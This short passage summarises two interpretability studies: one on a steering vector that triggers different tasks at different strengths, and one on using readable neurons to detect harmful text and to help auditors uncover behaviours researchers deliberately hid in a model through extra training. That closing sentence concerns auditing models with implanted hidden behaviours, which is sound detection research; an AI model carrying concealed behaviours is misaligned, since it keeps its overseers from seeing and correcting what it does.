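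An explanation of what a neuron does also has to account for how strongly the neuron fires. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that made a model do four different tasks when added to its hidden state at four different strengths. Hewitt looked for such a vector on purpose, so ordinary neurons may rarely behave like this. But the result shows that a vector's effect at one strength can't be reliably inferred from the words it promotes at another.

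Readable neurons can be useful without explaining a whole decision. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training.
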